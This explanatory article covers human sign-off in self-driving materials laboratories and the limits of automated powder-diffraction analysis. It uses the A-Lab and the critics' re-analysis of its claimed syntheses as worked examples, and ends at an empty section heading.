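# Human Sign-off and Verification in Self-Driving Materials Laboratories, and the Limits of Automated Synthesis

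## How a self-driving laboratory works and where people approve its work

In a self-driving laboratory, robots run experiments and software uses the results to choose the next ones. Chemists and materials scientists build these laboratories to search through far more recipes than a person at a bench could try. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) lists three parts: automated instruments, the AI that designs experiments, and orchestration software that schedules the machines and manages the data. According to *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* (Canty, Bennett and colleagues), self-driving laboratories differ from older high-throughput laboratories, which also run many samples, mainly in how they select experiments and adapt their methods. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving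 Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea, which is older than the name, to DENDRAL, a 1960s program that applied chemical rules to mass spectra to predict molecular structures.

People still approve the work at several points. Sign-off is a decision by a named, competent person that a recipe may run, a result is correct, or a material may be used. Following one sample through a real laboratory shows where people make these decisions.

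### One powder through the loop

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders by heating mixtures of solid ingredients. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes 17 days in which the lab tried 353 recipes for 57 target compounds. The corrected paper, published after other scientists disputed the original claims, reports that the lab made 36 of them. One of the 57 targets was CaFe₂P₂O₉, a calcium iron phosphate.

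The researchers searched the Materials Project, a public collection of calculated crystal structures, for theoretical compounds calculated to be stable or very nearly stable. They excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, along with compositions already in two compilations of published work. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 were expected to be stable in air. From those, the researchers manually selected 57 whose ingredients were easy to get.

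A recipe consists of a set of precursors (the starting materials that react to form the product) and a temperature. One model, trained on syntheses from the literature, ranks known materials by their similarity to the target and uses their precursors to generate up to five recipes. Another model predicts a temperature for each. The A-Lab averages these temperatures so that all the samples for one target can share a furnace. This saves time, but it means heating some mixtures at a different temperature from the one the model predicted for them.

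A person fills the precursor bottles. An automatic balance then weighs each powder into a vial, a centrifuge mixes the contents for nine minutes with ethanol and ten small ceramic balls, and a pipettor moves the slurry into a crucible to dry. A robot arm loads up to eight crucibles into a furnace. The temperature rises slowly to 300 °C, to give phosphate precursors time to react before they evaporate, then faster to the synthesis temperature, where it stays for four hours.

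After the product cools, the robots grind it and put it in an instrument for powder X-ray diffraction (XRD), which measures how a powder scatters X-rays. Atoms in a crystal lie in repeating planes. X-rays of wavelength λ scatter strongly only at angles θ for which nλ = 2d sin θ, where d is the spacing between planes and n is a whole number, so each crystal structure produces its own set of peaks. The positions of the peaks reflect the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where in it. A phase is a region of the sample with one crystal structure and a uniform composition. A powder may contain several phases, whose peaks overlap in one pattern.

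Interpretation takes two programs. A neural network, trained on 200 simulated patterns for each reference phase, proposes which phases are present. It makes the prediction 100 times with half its connections switched off at random, and the share of runs that agree serves as its confidence. The A-Lab had no measured pattern for its targets, so the network learned those from calculated structures. A second program then performs Rietveld refinement: it fits the whole diffraction pattern by adjusting the parameters of assumed crystal structures, such as their dimensions and the amount of each phase. The usual measure of misfit is the weighted profile residual,

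$$R_{wp} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i^{\text{obs}} - y_i^{\text{calc}})^2}{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i^{\text{obs}})^2}}$$

where the two y values are the measured and calculated intensities at the i-th angle, and the weight w gives less influence to noisier points. Lower is better. The number compares one curve with another, and the refinement can only adjust structures that somebody, or some program, has already put into it.

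If the target makes up more than half the sample, the search for that target ends. Otherwise, an algorithm called ARROWS3 proposes new precursors. It first repeats a failed recipe 300 °C cooler to identify the intermediate compounds that form, then raises the temperature in steps of 100 °C. For CaFe₂P₂O₉, it found a route through FePO₄ and Ca₃(PO₄)₂ that left an energy drop of only 8 meV per atom to drive the last reaction. A different route, through CaFe₃P₃O₁₃, left 77 meV per atom, and the yield of the target rose by about 70%. The lab then runs each new recipe, starting from the weighing step.

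### How software picks the next experiment

ARROWS3 relies on calculated reaction energies, but most laboratories use Bayesian optimization, which chooses the next experiment based on a statistical model's predictions and uncertainty. Lee and colleagues explain that it has two components: a surrogate model, which estimates the outcomes of experiments nobody has run, and an acquisition function, which uses those estimates to choose which experiment to run next.

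Suppose a laboratory is choosing among three furnace temperatures and wants the one with the highest yield (the numbers are invented). The surrogate model predicts a yield μ for each temperature, with an uncertainty σ, both in percentage points. A common acquisition function scores each temperature as μ + κσ, where a larger κ favors less explored temperatures. This example uses κ = 2.

| Temperature | Predicted yield μ | Uncertainty σ | Score μ + 2σ |
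|---|---|---|---|
| 800 °C | 70 | 2 | 74 |
| 900 °C | 62 | 10 | 82 |
| 1,000 °C | 40 | 15 | 70 |

The laboratory runs 900 °C. The model's best guess favours 800 °C, but 900 °C has more room to turn out better. With κ below 1 the top score would go to 800 °C, and with κ above 4.4 to 1,000 °C, so a person who sets κ has already made a decision about the search. Say the run yields 58%. The uncertainty at 900 °C shrinks to perhaps 2, its score falls to 62, and 800 °C comes next. (A real model would also revise its estimates for the neighbouring temperatures. The example leaves that out.)

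All of this requires reducing each experiment to a number. Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, object that such a laboratory produces optimized samples without explaining why they worked. Their alternative uses agents, which are language models that plan steps and call software or instruments to carry them out. The agents read diffraction patterns and electron micrographs, maintain written hypotheses, and deliberately test conditions that should fail if those hypotheses are right. This approach adds flexibility but also some risk. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a false sentence is merely undesirable, while a wrong command to a physical laboratory can break equipment, waste scarce material or endanger someone.

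### Automation, autonomy and the levels between them

Automation means that machines carry out tasks somebody has specified, while autonomy means that software decides which tasks to carry out, based on what it has measured. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) gives the example of a robot that changes samples a hundred times a second but follows a fixed script, which makes it highly automated but not at all autonomous. In the A-Lab, the arm that loads the furnace is an example of automation, and the ARROWS3 software is an example of autonomy.

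Several groups have adapted the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. The version in the 2025 review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* runs as follows.

| Level | Name | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assisted operation | Helps with defined laboratory tasks, such as dispensing liquids |
| 2 | Partial autonomy | Gives proactive help, such as generating protocols |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Completes at least one cycle of the scientific method on hypotheses that people supply, and needs people only for anomalies; the minimum for a self-driving laboratory |
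| 4 | High autonomy | Writes protocols, runs and analyses experiments, and adjusts its hypotheses to the results |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Automates the whole scientific method; not yet achieved |

Experts disagree about how autonomous the A-Lab is. Wu and colleagues put it at level 4 of this kind of scale. Le Houx uses a six-level scale of his own for large shared facilities such as X-ray and neutron sources, and puts the A-Lab at the top, as a loop that runs "entirely independent of human supervision". That is hard to reconcile with the account by Szymanski and colleagues, in which people chose the targets, refilled powders, cleaned sample holders, dealt with hardware faults and analysed patterns by hand when the automatic refinement fitted badly. The disagreement comes partly from loose vocabulary, since Canty and colleagues note that "closed loop" often leaves out restocking and maintenance.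 A level also describes what a system can do, so a level 4 system can interpret its own data but may do so incorrectly.

Many researchers don't want full automation. *Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery* (Hung, Yager and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of the field with 102 responses. Only 26% of respondents were comfortable automating their whole workflow. The rest wanted to keep doing tasks such as forming hypotheses, designing experiments and interpreting data themselves. Respondents experienced in automation had no worries about trusting it, while the less experienced wanted a non-automated way to validate what it produced. The survey recruited respondents by email and social media, so the percentages are a rough guide. It also measured preferences, which are weak evidence about where human checks catch errors.

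### Four points of sign-off

Before a run, a person approves the recipe and its hazards. The reviewer needs to know the precursors and quantities, the full heating programme, which gases the mixture may release and where they will go, and how far the software may change any of these without new approval. Ammonium phosphates give off ammonia when heated, but a list of precursors ranked by similarity to known materials does not show this hazard. Software can do part of this check. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a simulation that each protocol must pass before it is run, with rules for container volumes, clearances and incompatible chemicals, though the simulation can only enforce rules that someone has thought to write.

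During the run, people must decide how to handle faults. Wu and colleagues staged three: a vial transfer that stopped halfway, a missing vial holder at the start, and a dropped vial. Their operators corrected these faults using a remotely controlled robot arm and its camera. Someone must also decide whether the sample is still valid, which is arguably harder than getting the robot moving again. A fallen vial may have lost powder or picked some up, so the reviewer needs to know what had happened to the sample before the fault and which other samples it could have touched. The system in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* assembles this history by matching each line of code with video and a record of every container.

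After a run, somebody has to confirm what the product is and whether the measured property is real. For a powder, the reviewer needs the measured diffraction pattern, the calculated pattern, the difference between them, the list of phases the software considered, and preferably a measurement that depends on a different property of the sample, such as elemental analysis. *Verifiable pXRD* (2026) still calls reliable autonomous structure determination from powder diffraction elusive. When Szymanski and colleagues manually rechecked the A-Lab's successes, they asked whether any known phase other than the target could account for the peaks. If one could, they compared its fit with the target's.

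Organic chemists have an advantage here. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose and interpret measurements in a search for the best way to make a known dye. Three chemists independently reviewed the agent's identification of the product. The team then synthesized an authentic sample of the dye by a published method and found that it gave the same signals, a comparison that isn't possible for a laboratory making a compound for the first time.

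A reviewer must decide separately whether a material is ready for publication or use, because a correctly identified powder may still be already known, unrepeatable or useless. To check novelty, the reviewer must search earlier reports, including those on closely related compositions. In their *Author Correction* of January 2026, Szymanski and colleagues acknowledged that "novel" had meant new to their platform and not necessarily new to science. To check reproducibility, the reviewer needs repeats from separate batches. Liu and colleagues ran each reaction condition once, which is enough to show that their system works, and they avoided ranking three middling conditions that differed by about the measurement error. The reviewer can judge a material's fitness only for a stated use. Where failure could injure people, the material also requires qualification, which is documented testing of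 both the material and its production process.

Approval at any of these points can be a formality. It counts as review only if the person can find an error and has the power to refuse approval. To find an error, they need the raw data, the software's conclusion and the alternatives it rejected, as well as enough competence and time to judge them. Time is the scarcest of these. The A-Lab's 353 experiments in 17 days average about 21 diffraction patterns a day. At half an hour each, one expert would need more than ten hours a day to review them all, and would start approving results without checking them.

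Liu and colleagues responded to the same pressure by moving approval to the campaign as a whole. A researcher approved the campaign's limits once (its objective, method, number of injections and permitted samples) and separately switched the agent on. Software then enforced the limits and refused or deferred 12 requests, in a campaign with 465 tool calls. These were operational checks, such as whether the instrument was free, and none of them assessed chemical hazard. About twenty minutes after approval, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured, and the limit rose from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was written directly into the campaign record, bypassing the approval step. This did no harm here, but a limit that can be changed this way protects less than it appears to. The design also relies on people to handle exceptions,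 which works only if the software recognizes them, and it may miss a confident wrong answer because that looks like a routine result.

### Why a wrong label inside the loop costs more

In the example of the three furnace temperatures, if the sample from 900 °C contains 58% target but the analysis software mistakes an impurity for more of the target and reports 90%, the score at 900 °C becomes 94 instead of 62. The laboratory then does its next runs at and around 900 °C, and tests 800 °C, the better prospect, later or not at all. Random noise would do less damage, because repeats average it out. Software that confuses two patterns once will probably confuse them again, and each repeat then lowers the model's estimated uncertainty about the wrong value.

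The A-Lab logs every reaction between two phases that its software infers from the data, and it uses this log for all its targets. It recorded 88 such reactions in the 17 days. When a precursor set produces the same intermediates as an earlier unsuccessful recipe, the ARROWS3 algorithm drops that set without trying it at higher temperatures. Szymanski and colleagues report that this can shrink the search by up to 80%. But if the software misidentifies an intermediate, it may discard a recipe that would have worked, and no experimental result would reveal the mistake. The researchers argue that the automated analysis is generally reliable for the majority phase, which guides the search, and this limits the damage. They also concede that the analysis may not identify mixtures conclusively, and intermediates often occur in mixtures.

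An error at the end of the loop is easier to repair. The A-Lab team could re-refine its stored patterns years later and correct the count of successes. But that re-analysis did not inform the laboratory's decisions, and it cannot recover experiments that were ruled out because of a wrong label. If expert time is short, an hour spent checking the first few identifications of a campaign is probably more useful than an hour spent on the last few.

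Several kinds of evidence bear on which of these checks need a person. Crystallographers base their arguments on what a diffraction pattern leaves undetermined. Independent groups re-analyse the data behind announced discoveries, and others score analysis software against expert answers. Operators of working laboratories report what they still do by hand, engineers deliberately cause faults and hazards, and some teams compare campaigns with and without human steering. Safety-critical industries have written down the tests a material must pass before anyone relies on it.

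## Why a good diffraction match does not prove what was made

A refinement adjusts only the structures it is given, so a low R_wp does not rule out other structures that would fit equally well. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) makes the fullest case that this matters for self-driving laboratories. In it, Leeman, Liu and colleagues, solid-state chemists at Princeton and University College London, use the A-Lab's published patterns as examples.

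### Different structures with the same pattern

A detector records how strong each scattered wave is, but not how the crests of different waves line up, so the measured intensities depend only on the separations between pairs of atoms. A single crystal gives both the length and the direction of each separation. A powder contains grains in every orientation, so the directions average out and only the lengths remain.

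Two different structures can have the same set of distances between atoms. In an invented example, a row of atoms repeats every eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, with four identical atoms in each repeat. If the atoms sit at 0, 1, 3 and 4, the distances between pairs (counted the shorter way round the repeat) are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4. If the atom at 1 moves to position 5, it is still 2 away from the atom at 3, but its distance from the atom at 0 changes from 1 to 3, and its distance from the atom at 4 changes from 3 to 1. The list of distances is the same, so the diffraction pattern is too, even though the atoms now form a group of three and a single atom instead of two pairs.

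Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Can single crystal X-ray diffraction determine a structure uniquely?*, wrote a program that looks for moves of this kind in real crystals and ran it on 139,184 entries in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main collection of published inorganic structures. When the program treated all atoms as the same element, 965 structures had a different "sister" with exactly the same powder pattern. When it distinguished the elements, 42 did, or about 3 in 10,000. Of those 42, 31 also had a sister that even a perfect single-crystal measurement could not separate from the original. Exact duplicates therefore look rare, but the program finds only one kind, so the true number may be higher.

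Near-duplicates matter more in practice. Shen and colleagues point to two database entries for SrCrF₄, one with four fluorine atoms in a square around each chromium and one with the four in a tetrahedron. Most of the calculated peaks agree well, but three differ by 3%, 10% and 16%. Shen and colleagues prefer the square because chromium in this state usually bonds that way, so their choice rests on chemistry as much as on the fit. Such differences are even harder to see in real measurements. *XRDiff* (2026), which tries to predict structures from powder patterns, notes that noise and peak broadening make inferring a structure from a real pattern more ambiguous than from a simulated one.

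### Extra parameters improve any fit

A cubic crystal has one adjustable cell length, while a crystal of the lowest symmetry has three lengths and three angles. Symmetry also no longer ties its atoms to each other, so their positions become adjustable too. The symmetric model is a special case of the less symmetric one, so a full refinement of the less symmetric model can always fit at least as well, whether or not the loss of symmetry is real. Leeman and colleagues advise choosing the more symmetric model when the two fits are comparable. The same caution applies to mixtures, including the mixtures of known compounds that sceptics offer as alternatives, because each added phase has its own adjustable amount and cell dimensions.

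R_wp also does not distinguish between kinds of misfit. A slightly wrong peak shape can raise it as much as a peak missing entirely from the model, but the missing peak may mean that the whole identification is wrong. Szymanski and colleagues trained the A-Lab's refinement program by rewarding it for lowering R_wp in few steps. This reward is sensible for fitting a given structure, but it does not train the program to look for a different one.

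A diffraction scan can leave out the peak that would distinguish two structures. The A-Lab's target MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ has magnesium and copper on separate sites, while a known compound of the same composition has them mixed. According to Leeman and colleagues, the main difference between the two patterns is a peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's measurements started at 10°.

### Elements that X-rays barely distinguish

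In an ordered crystal each element has its own sites, while in a compositionally disordered one different elements share the same sites at random. X-rays scatter from electrons, so a diffraction pattern can reveal ordering only if the elements have clearly different numbers of electrons.

X-ray diffraction has difficulty distinguishing ions with the same number of electrons, as the A-Lab's lead-antimony pyrochlores show. Pyrochlores are oxides with two kinds of metal site. In these, lead fills one kind, and antimony shares the other with a second metal such as tin or indium. The Materials Project predicted ordered versions, in which antimony and the second metal occupy separate sites. Chemists had already reported disordered versions, with the two metals mixed, in 1985 and 1986. The ions Sn⁴⁺, Sb⁵⁺ and In³⁺ all have 46 electrons. Leeman and colleagues calculated the patterns of the ordered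 and disordered tin compounds and found them almost completely identical. They could fit the A-Lab's data with the known disordered compound plus a little tin oxide.

The diffraction pattern is not enough to determine whether the A-Lab's sample was ordered or disordered. The same limit applies to the older work. According to the list of earlier reports in the A-Lab supplement, the 1986 identification of the tin compound also relied on powder XRD, with disorder giving the best fit. The objection to the A-Lab's claim rests on the burden of proof, since a known, more symmetric structure explains the data and nobody has presented evidence for the ordering that would make the material different.

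The argument is weaker for some other members of the family. Leeman and colleagues group hafnium with tin and indium as scattering X-rays much as antimony does, but this appears to be a mistake, because Hf⁴⁺ has 68 electrons, far more than antimony. Careful measurement of the peak heights should be more likely to reveal order in compounds with hafnium, zirconium or iron.

### Mg₃NiO₄ worked through

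Magnesium has 12 electrons and nickel has 28, a large enough difference for diffraction to test for ordering here. The A-Lab first heated MgO and NiO at 1,000 °C without success. The researchers then reground the product by hand, reheated it for four hours and reported a pure phase.

MgO and NiO both have the rock-salt structure, in which metal and oxygen atoms alternate along all three axes. They also form a solid solution, a single phase whose composition can vary continuously between the two, with magnesium and nickel randomly distributed over the metal sites. The predicted Mg₃NiO₄ keeps this framework but has nickel at the corners of each cubic cell and magnesium at the centres of its faces.

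Now slice the predicted crystal parallel to a face of the cube. Layers whose metal atoms are half nickel and half magnesium alternate with layers whose metal atoms are all magnesium, so the structure repeats every full cell length, about 4.203 Å (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). With the common copper X-ray source, whose wavelength is 1.5406 Å, the Bragg equation gives

$$\sin\theta = \frac{\lambda}{2d} = \frac{1.5406}{2 \times 4.203} = 0.183, \qquad 2\theta \approx 21.1^\circ$$

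where 2θ is the angle on the horizontal axis of a diffraction pattern. In the disordered crystal, every layer has the same average composition. The layers then repeat every half cell length, and the waves from neighbouring layers cancel at 21.1°. So the ordered compound should have a peak there and the solid solution should not. The A-Lab's pattern has none. The structure that Szymanski and colleagues used for their final fit in fact had the two metals already mixed.

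The size of the cell gives a second clue. Vegard's law, a rule of thumb, holds that the cell length of a solid solution changes in proportion to its composition. Leeman and colleagues take 4.214 Å for MgO, 4.1718 Å for NiO and 4.20311 Å for the A-Lab's product. The nickel share of the metal sites is then

$$x = \frac{4.214 - 4.20311}{4.214 - 4.1718} = \frac{0.01089}{0.0422} \approx 0.26$$

The recipe called for 25%. A solid solution with 25% nickel was already known: the A-Lab supplement lists a 1992 paper that reports it.

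The agreement is less exact than it looks. An error of 0.001 Å in the product's cell length changes the calculated composition by more than two percentage points. Applying the same interpolation to the known compound MgNiO₂, whose reported cell length is 4.1889 Å, gives 59% nickel instead of 50%. This is partly because the law is only approximate here. *Composition dependence of the lattice parameter in NicMg1-cO solid solutions* reports precise measurements showing that cell length did not change linearly with composition. Grain size also affects cell length, according to *Lattice variation as a function of concentration and grain size*, though the severe effects appeared in nanometre-sized grains, and samples heated to 800 °C or more had much larger grains.

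The cell length is therefore good evidence that the two oxides combined into one phase of roughly the intended composition. It is weak evidence about ordering, because an ordered crystal of that composition could have much the same cell length. The missing peak rules out ordering over long distances, but very small ordered regions would give a peak too broad to notice. *X-ray absorption spectroscopy study of NicMg1-cO solid solutions* (1995) tested for such regions in other samples by counting the metal atoms around each nickel atom, and the counts agreed with random mixing. The A-Lab's product is most likely the same solid solution, though a different synthesis might still produce the ordered compound, as Leeman and colleagues say.

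### Why the calculations missed the disorder

The Materials Project computes energies with density functional theory, the standard quantum-mechanical method for crystals. The method requires a whole atom at every position in a repeating cell. It can't put a quarter of a nickel atom and three quarters of a magnesium atom on one site, so the database represents each compound as ordered.

The calculated energies also apply at absolute zero. At a temperature T, the stable arrangement is the one with the lowest free energy, G = H − TS, where H is roughly the energy and S, the entropy, grows with the number of ways to arrange the atoms. At absolute zero the second term vanishes. In a furnace at 1,000 °C (1,273 K) it doesn't. For a site that is 25% nickel and 75% magnesium, ideal random mixing contributes

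$$TS_{\text{mix}} = -k_B T\,(0.25\ln 0.25 + 0.75\ln 0.75) = 0.562 \times 109.7\ \text{meV} \approx 62\ \text{meV}$$

per metal atom, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Counting the oxygen atoms too, that is about 31 meV per atom.

This is large compared with the A-Lab's cutoff for selecting targets, which accepted compounds calculated to lie within 10 meV per atom of stability. Szymanski and colleagues list a driving force of only 11 meV per atom for forming ordered Mg₃NiO₄. If that figure is relative to separate MgO and NiO, the ordered compound would be more stable than the solid solution only below about 450 K (180 °C), where metal atoms in an oxide barely move. The prediction could therefore be correct at absolute zero but a poor guide to what the furnace produces.

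The estimate assumes that the metals mix completely at random and that mixing neither absorbs nor releases energy. The assumption is reasonable for this pair of oxides. *Thermodynamic study of the NiO-MgO system* measured near-ideal behaviour between 1,073 and 1,473 K, although its results for magnesium-rich samples were anomalous at the lower temperatures. It would be a bad assumption for metals of very different size or charge. Leeman and colleagues give the example of SrTiO₃, where strontium and titanium hardly ever swap places.

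Some methods for calculating disorder use averaged, imaginary atoms, while others average over many arrangements of whole atoms in a larger cell. These methods need more computation or are less accurate, and as far as Leeman and colleagues know, the Materials Project uses none of them. A less demanding remedy would be for software to flag every target in which similar metals could mix, and to require a test for ordering before anyone claims to have made that target.

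### Testing the known alternatives

Whether a disordered product counts as a success depends on the claim. Szymanski and colleagues count either an ordered or a partially disordered version of the target as a success. That standard is fair for judging whether a recipe yields a given composition in a given framework, but poor for judging novelty, because the disordered version is often already known. Leeman and colleagues also argue that the two versions are different materials, because disorder changes the magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties of oxides.

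"New" is harder to define for these solids than for molecules. A molecule has whole numbers of atoms, but sodium and potassium chloride can form Na₁₋ₓKₓCl with any x between 0 and 1, and chemists may disagree about whether x = 0.1 and x = 0.2 are different materials. Leeman and colleagues ask researchers to state how a material differs from known ones and give evidence of that difference. If the claimed difference is ordering, researchers have to demonstrate the ordering itself, because a good overall fit isn't enough to establish it.

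Leeman and colleagues also object to checking only whether the target fits. For a reaction between elements X, Y and Z that aims at XYZ, the reviewer should also try the unreacted precursors, simpler compounds such as XY and YZ, other known compounds of all three elements, and likely contaminants. For the target Ba₂ZrSnO₆, for example, the published fit left several strong peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with two leftover precursors, SnO₂ and ZrO₂, and two known barium compounds. A four-phase fit has many adjustable parameters, so the good match alone is weak support. It is more persuasive because two of the phases were starting materials and the other two are known products of the same ingredients.

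Szymanski and colleagues report that when they later compared the 36 successes manually with known phases, none could be fitted satisfactorily without the target. This is the right kind of test, but its result depends on how the reviewer classifies the candidates. If the reviewer counts a known solid solution as a disordered version of the target, the target will pass without any check of whether the material was already known.

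### What other measurements add

Some measurements cannot distinguish between competing explanations, however accurate they are. The table lists the expected results for three possible products of the Mg₃NiO₄ recipe.

| Measurement | Unreacted MgO and NiO | Disordered solid solution | Ordered Mg₃NiO₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elemental analysis of the whole sample | 3 Mg to 1 Ni | 3 Mg to 1 Ni | 3 Mg to 1 Ni |
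| Elemental analysis of single grains | Some grains with only Mg, others with only Ni | 3 Mg to 1 Ni in each | 3 Mg to 1 Ni in each |
| Powder XRD | Two closely spaced sets of rock-salt peaks | One set | One set, plus the peak near 21.1° |
| X-ray absorption (the 12 nearest metal atoms around each nickel) | All nickel | On average 3 nickel and 9 magnesium | All magnesium |

The first row shows why bulk composition misleads in a mixture. The analysis averages over everything in the crucible, so the result matches the recipe unless something evaporated or spilled. It can still detect such losses. When attempts to make CaCr₂P₂O₉ failed, the A-Lab team measured 0.37 phosphorus atoms per metal atom instead of the recipe's 0.66, which showed that phosphate had escaped during heating. To learn the composition of one phase, the laboratory needs either a nearly pure sample or a method that examines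 grains one at a time. This is one reason Leeman and colleagues call the A-Lab's threshold of more than 50% target unusual.

An electron microscope can also record a diffraction pattern from a single grain. The pattern consists of separate spots, so a weak spot caused by ordering is not hidden under a strong peak from another phase. But electrons scatter several times within a grain, which makes the intensities harder to interpret, and a few grains may not represent the powder.

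Neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei, with a strength that does not follow the number of electrons. Leeman and colleagues cite neutron work on phosphates that contain nickel with either zinc or cobalt, metals that look much alike to X-rays. The neutron work showed that nickel slightly prefers the smaller of two sites. Disorder is not always present, though. The A-Lab supplement cites a 1991 study that used both neutron and X-ray diffraction on a compound with almost the composition of the target KNaTi₂(PO₅)₂ and found its potassium and sodium mostly or completely ordered. Neutrons would help less with the tin pyrochlore, because tin and antimony nuclei differ by only about a tenth in how strongly they scatter.

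*High Throughput Software for Powder Diffraction and its Application to Heterogeneous Catalysis* (2010) notes that peaks hardly overlap in single-crystal data, while overlap is a major problem in powder data. Leeman and colleagues suggest that discovery might go faster if laboratories used single-crystal diffraction for the analysis step. However, the A-Lab's process of grinding and heating powders is not designed to grow single crystals. Single-crystal diffraction also doesn't solve the problem of telling apart similar elements such as tin and antimony, which have nearly the same number of electrons.

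### More evidence, not necessarily more people

These limits apply to anyone who reads a powder pattern. A crystallographer cannot see the ordering in the tin pyrochlore's pattern any better than the A-Lab's software could, and would also have to send the sample for another measurement. The theoretical argument therefore supports requiring more evidence before sign-off, but it does not show whether a person must gather or judge that evidence.

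Much of the check on Mg₃NiO₄ would be easy to automate. Software can simulate the ordered and disordered structures, examine the measured pattern at the angles where the two simulations differ most, and report the result as undecided when the difference is smaller than the noise. *Dara* (2025), a program for identifying phases, already groups candidates with similar patterns instead of returning a single answer. Robots can carry a sample to a second instrument. Neutrons come from reactors and accelerators, so access to them is limited for human chemists as well.

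Choosing the alternatives is harder to automate. Leeman and colleagues write that an expert considers which other models need testing and how the result bears on the wider research question, and that automated refinement must learn to do the same. A database search finds only some of the alternatives. The Materials Project has no disordered compounds, and the ICSD lacks many known compounds. The A-Lab supplement gives no database entry for the 1992 solid solution, so a program that searched only the ICSD would have found the similar MgNiO₂ but not the exact match. A program that also searched the literature might have found it, as might a chemist who remembered that MgO and NiO mix freely.

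The A-Lab paper had experienced materials scientists among its authors and passed peer review, but its authors later had to correct claims of novelty. A reviewer who sees only a good fit and a low R_wp can make the same mistake as the software.

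## What re-analysis of announced discoveries found

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, a success rate of 71%. As far as they knew, 52 of the 58 had never been made before. The researchers then obtained two more, Mg₃NiO₄ and Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂, by regrinding or reheating failed samples themselves, for a total of 43.

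The A-Lab stopped working on a target once its software estimated a yield above 50%. According to Leeman and colleagues, however, seven of the 41 samples counted as successes contained less than 50% target by weight, and the A-Lab team classed them as partial successes. The count of 41 therefore included any sample in which the software had found some of the target.

Szymanski and colleagues trained the A-Lab's refinement program on only eight diffraction patterns, all of the same compound, Li₂MnO₃, and tested it on three mixtures of Li₂CO₃ and MnO₂. It recovered the proportions reasonably well, which is evidence that it can measure the amounts of two simple, known compounds, but the test did not check whether it would reject a phase that wasn't there.

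The program could also change a crystal's cell dimensions by up to 10% before resetting them. Some adjustment was necessary because the calculated cell volumes were off by 1.8% on average, even after a machine-learned correction. But the series of solid solutions from MgO to NiO spans only about 1% in cell length, so a 10% allowance was more than enough for the program to shift a predicted pattern until it matched that of a known, related compound.

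### The critics' re-analysis

Leeman and colleagues raised their objections soon after publication and set them out in full in March 2024. They worked from the graphs in the A-Lab supplement. They had trouble picking out the measured data points with their digitizing software, so they traced the calculated curve and the difference curve and added the two. They also lacked the instrument's settings, so they had to estimate the peak shapes from the patterns.

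The critics call this tracing process "certainly not ideal". Tracing errors can distort a weak peak or the ratio between two peaks, so the method is a poor basis for judging which of two similar structures fits slightly better. It is much less likely to create a false strong peak or hide a real one. The critics' most serious complaints concern strong peaks that the published fits left unexplained, which readers can check in the original graphs. For many compounds, though, the critics only looked up known phases with peaks in the right places and did not do a full refinement.

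They sorted their objections to 36 of the claimed successes into four types. (The other seven, the partial successes, are discussed in their text but left out of the count.)

| Objection | Compounds affected, of 36 | What is in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Very poor fit | 18 | Whether the target is present, and how much of it |
| Structure file differs from the prediction | 8 | Whether the fitted structure is the predicted one |
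| No evidence of ordering | 24 | Whether the product differs from a known disordered compound |
| Already known compound | 3 | Novelty only |

Many of the 36 compounds have more than one problem, and only CaFe₂P₂O₉ has none. The lack of evidence for ordering is the only problem for 13 of the 24 compounds in the third row.

KMn₃O₆ has the first three problems. The published fit misses some of the strongest peaks. A known layered oxide, K₀.₃MnO₂, has its main peaks in the right places. It forms above 800 °C when potassium permanganate breaks down, and the A-Lab had heated its sample to 1,000 °C. The oxide's peak heights do not match well, so Leeman and colleagues conclude only that one or more of the known layered oxides is the more likely product.

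Some patterns are direct evidence against the predicted ordering. In Mg₃MnNi₃O₈, ordering the magnesium and nickel should raise a peak at 18.4° from 33% to 59% of the height of the tallest peak. The A-Lab's fitted model greatly overestimates that peak. In Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂, one of the partial successes, ordering should produce a very strong peak at 17.9°, but the measured pattern lacks it.

Other compounds can't be identified from their diffraction patterns alone. Ordering in MgTi₂NiO₆ would change the peak heights only slightly, and Leeman and colleagues could fit the data with the known disordered compound and 2% nickel oxide. The critics list CaNi(PO₃)₄ under ordering, but its problem is more basic. Its simulated pattern is almost identical to that of Ni₂(PO₃)₄, which contains no calcium, so a matching pattern would not show that any calcium entered the crystal. Measuring the composition of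 single grains would help.

Leeman and colleagues accept that the A-Lab made three of its 58 targets, or 5%: CaFe₂P₂O₉, MnAgO₂ and Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂. They find the pattern convincing only for the first, and accept the other two mainly because other chemists had already made them. They count no new materials, since all three were in the literature by the time the A-Lab paper appeared.

The 5% figure is the share of targets for which Leeman and colleagues accepted the evidence, and the share the A-Lab made could be higher. They write that the data for at least 40 of the 43 compounds can support the opposite conclusion, that the A-Lab did not make the predicted material. The data favor that conclusion for Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂, but they fit both conclusions about equally well for MgTi₂NiO₆.

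### The authors' response and the critics' reply

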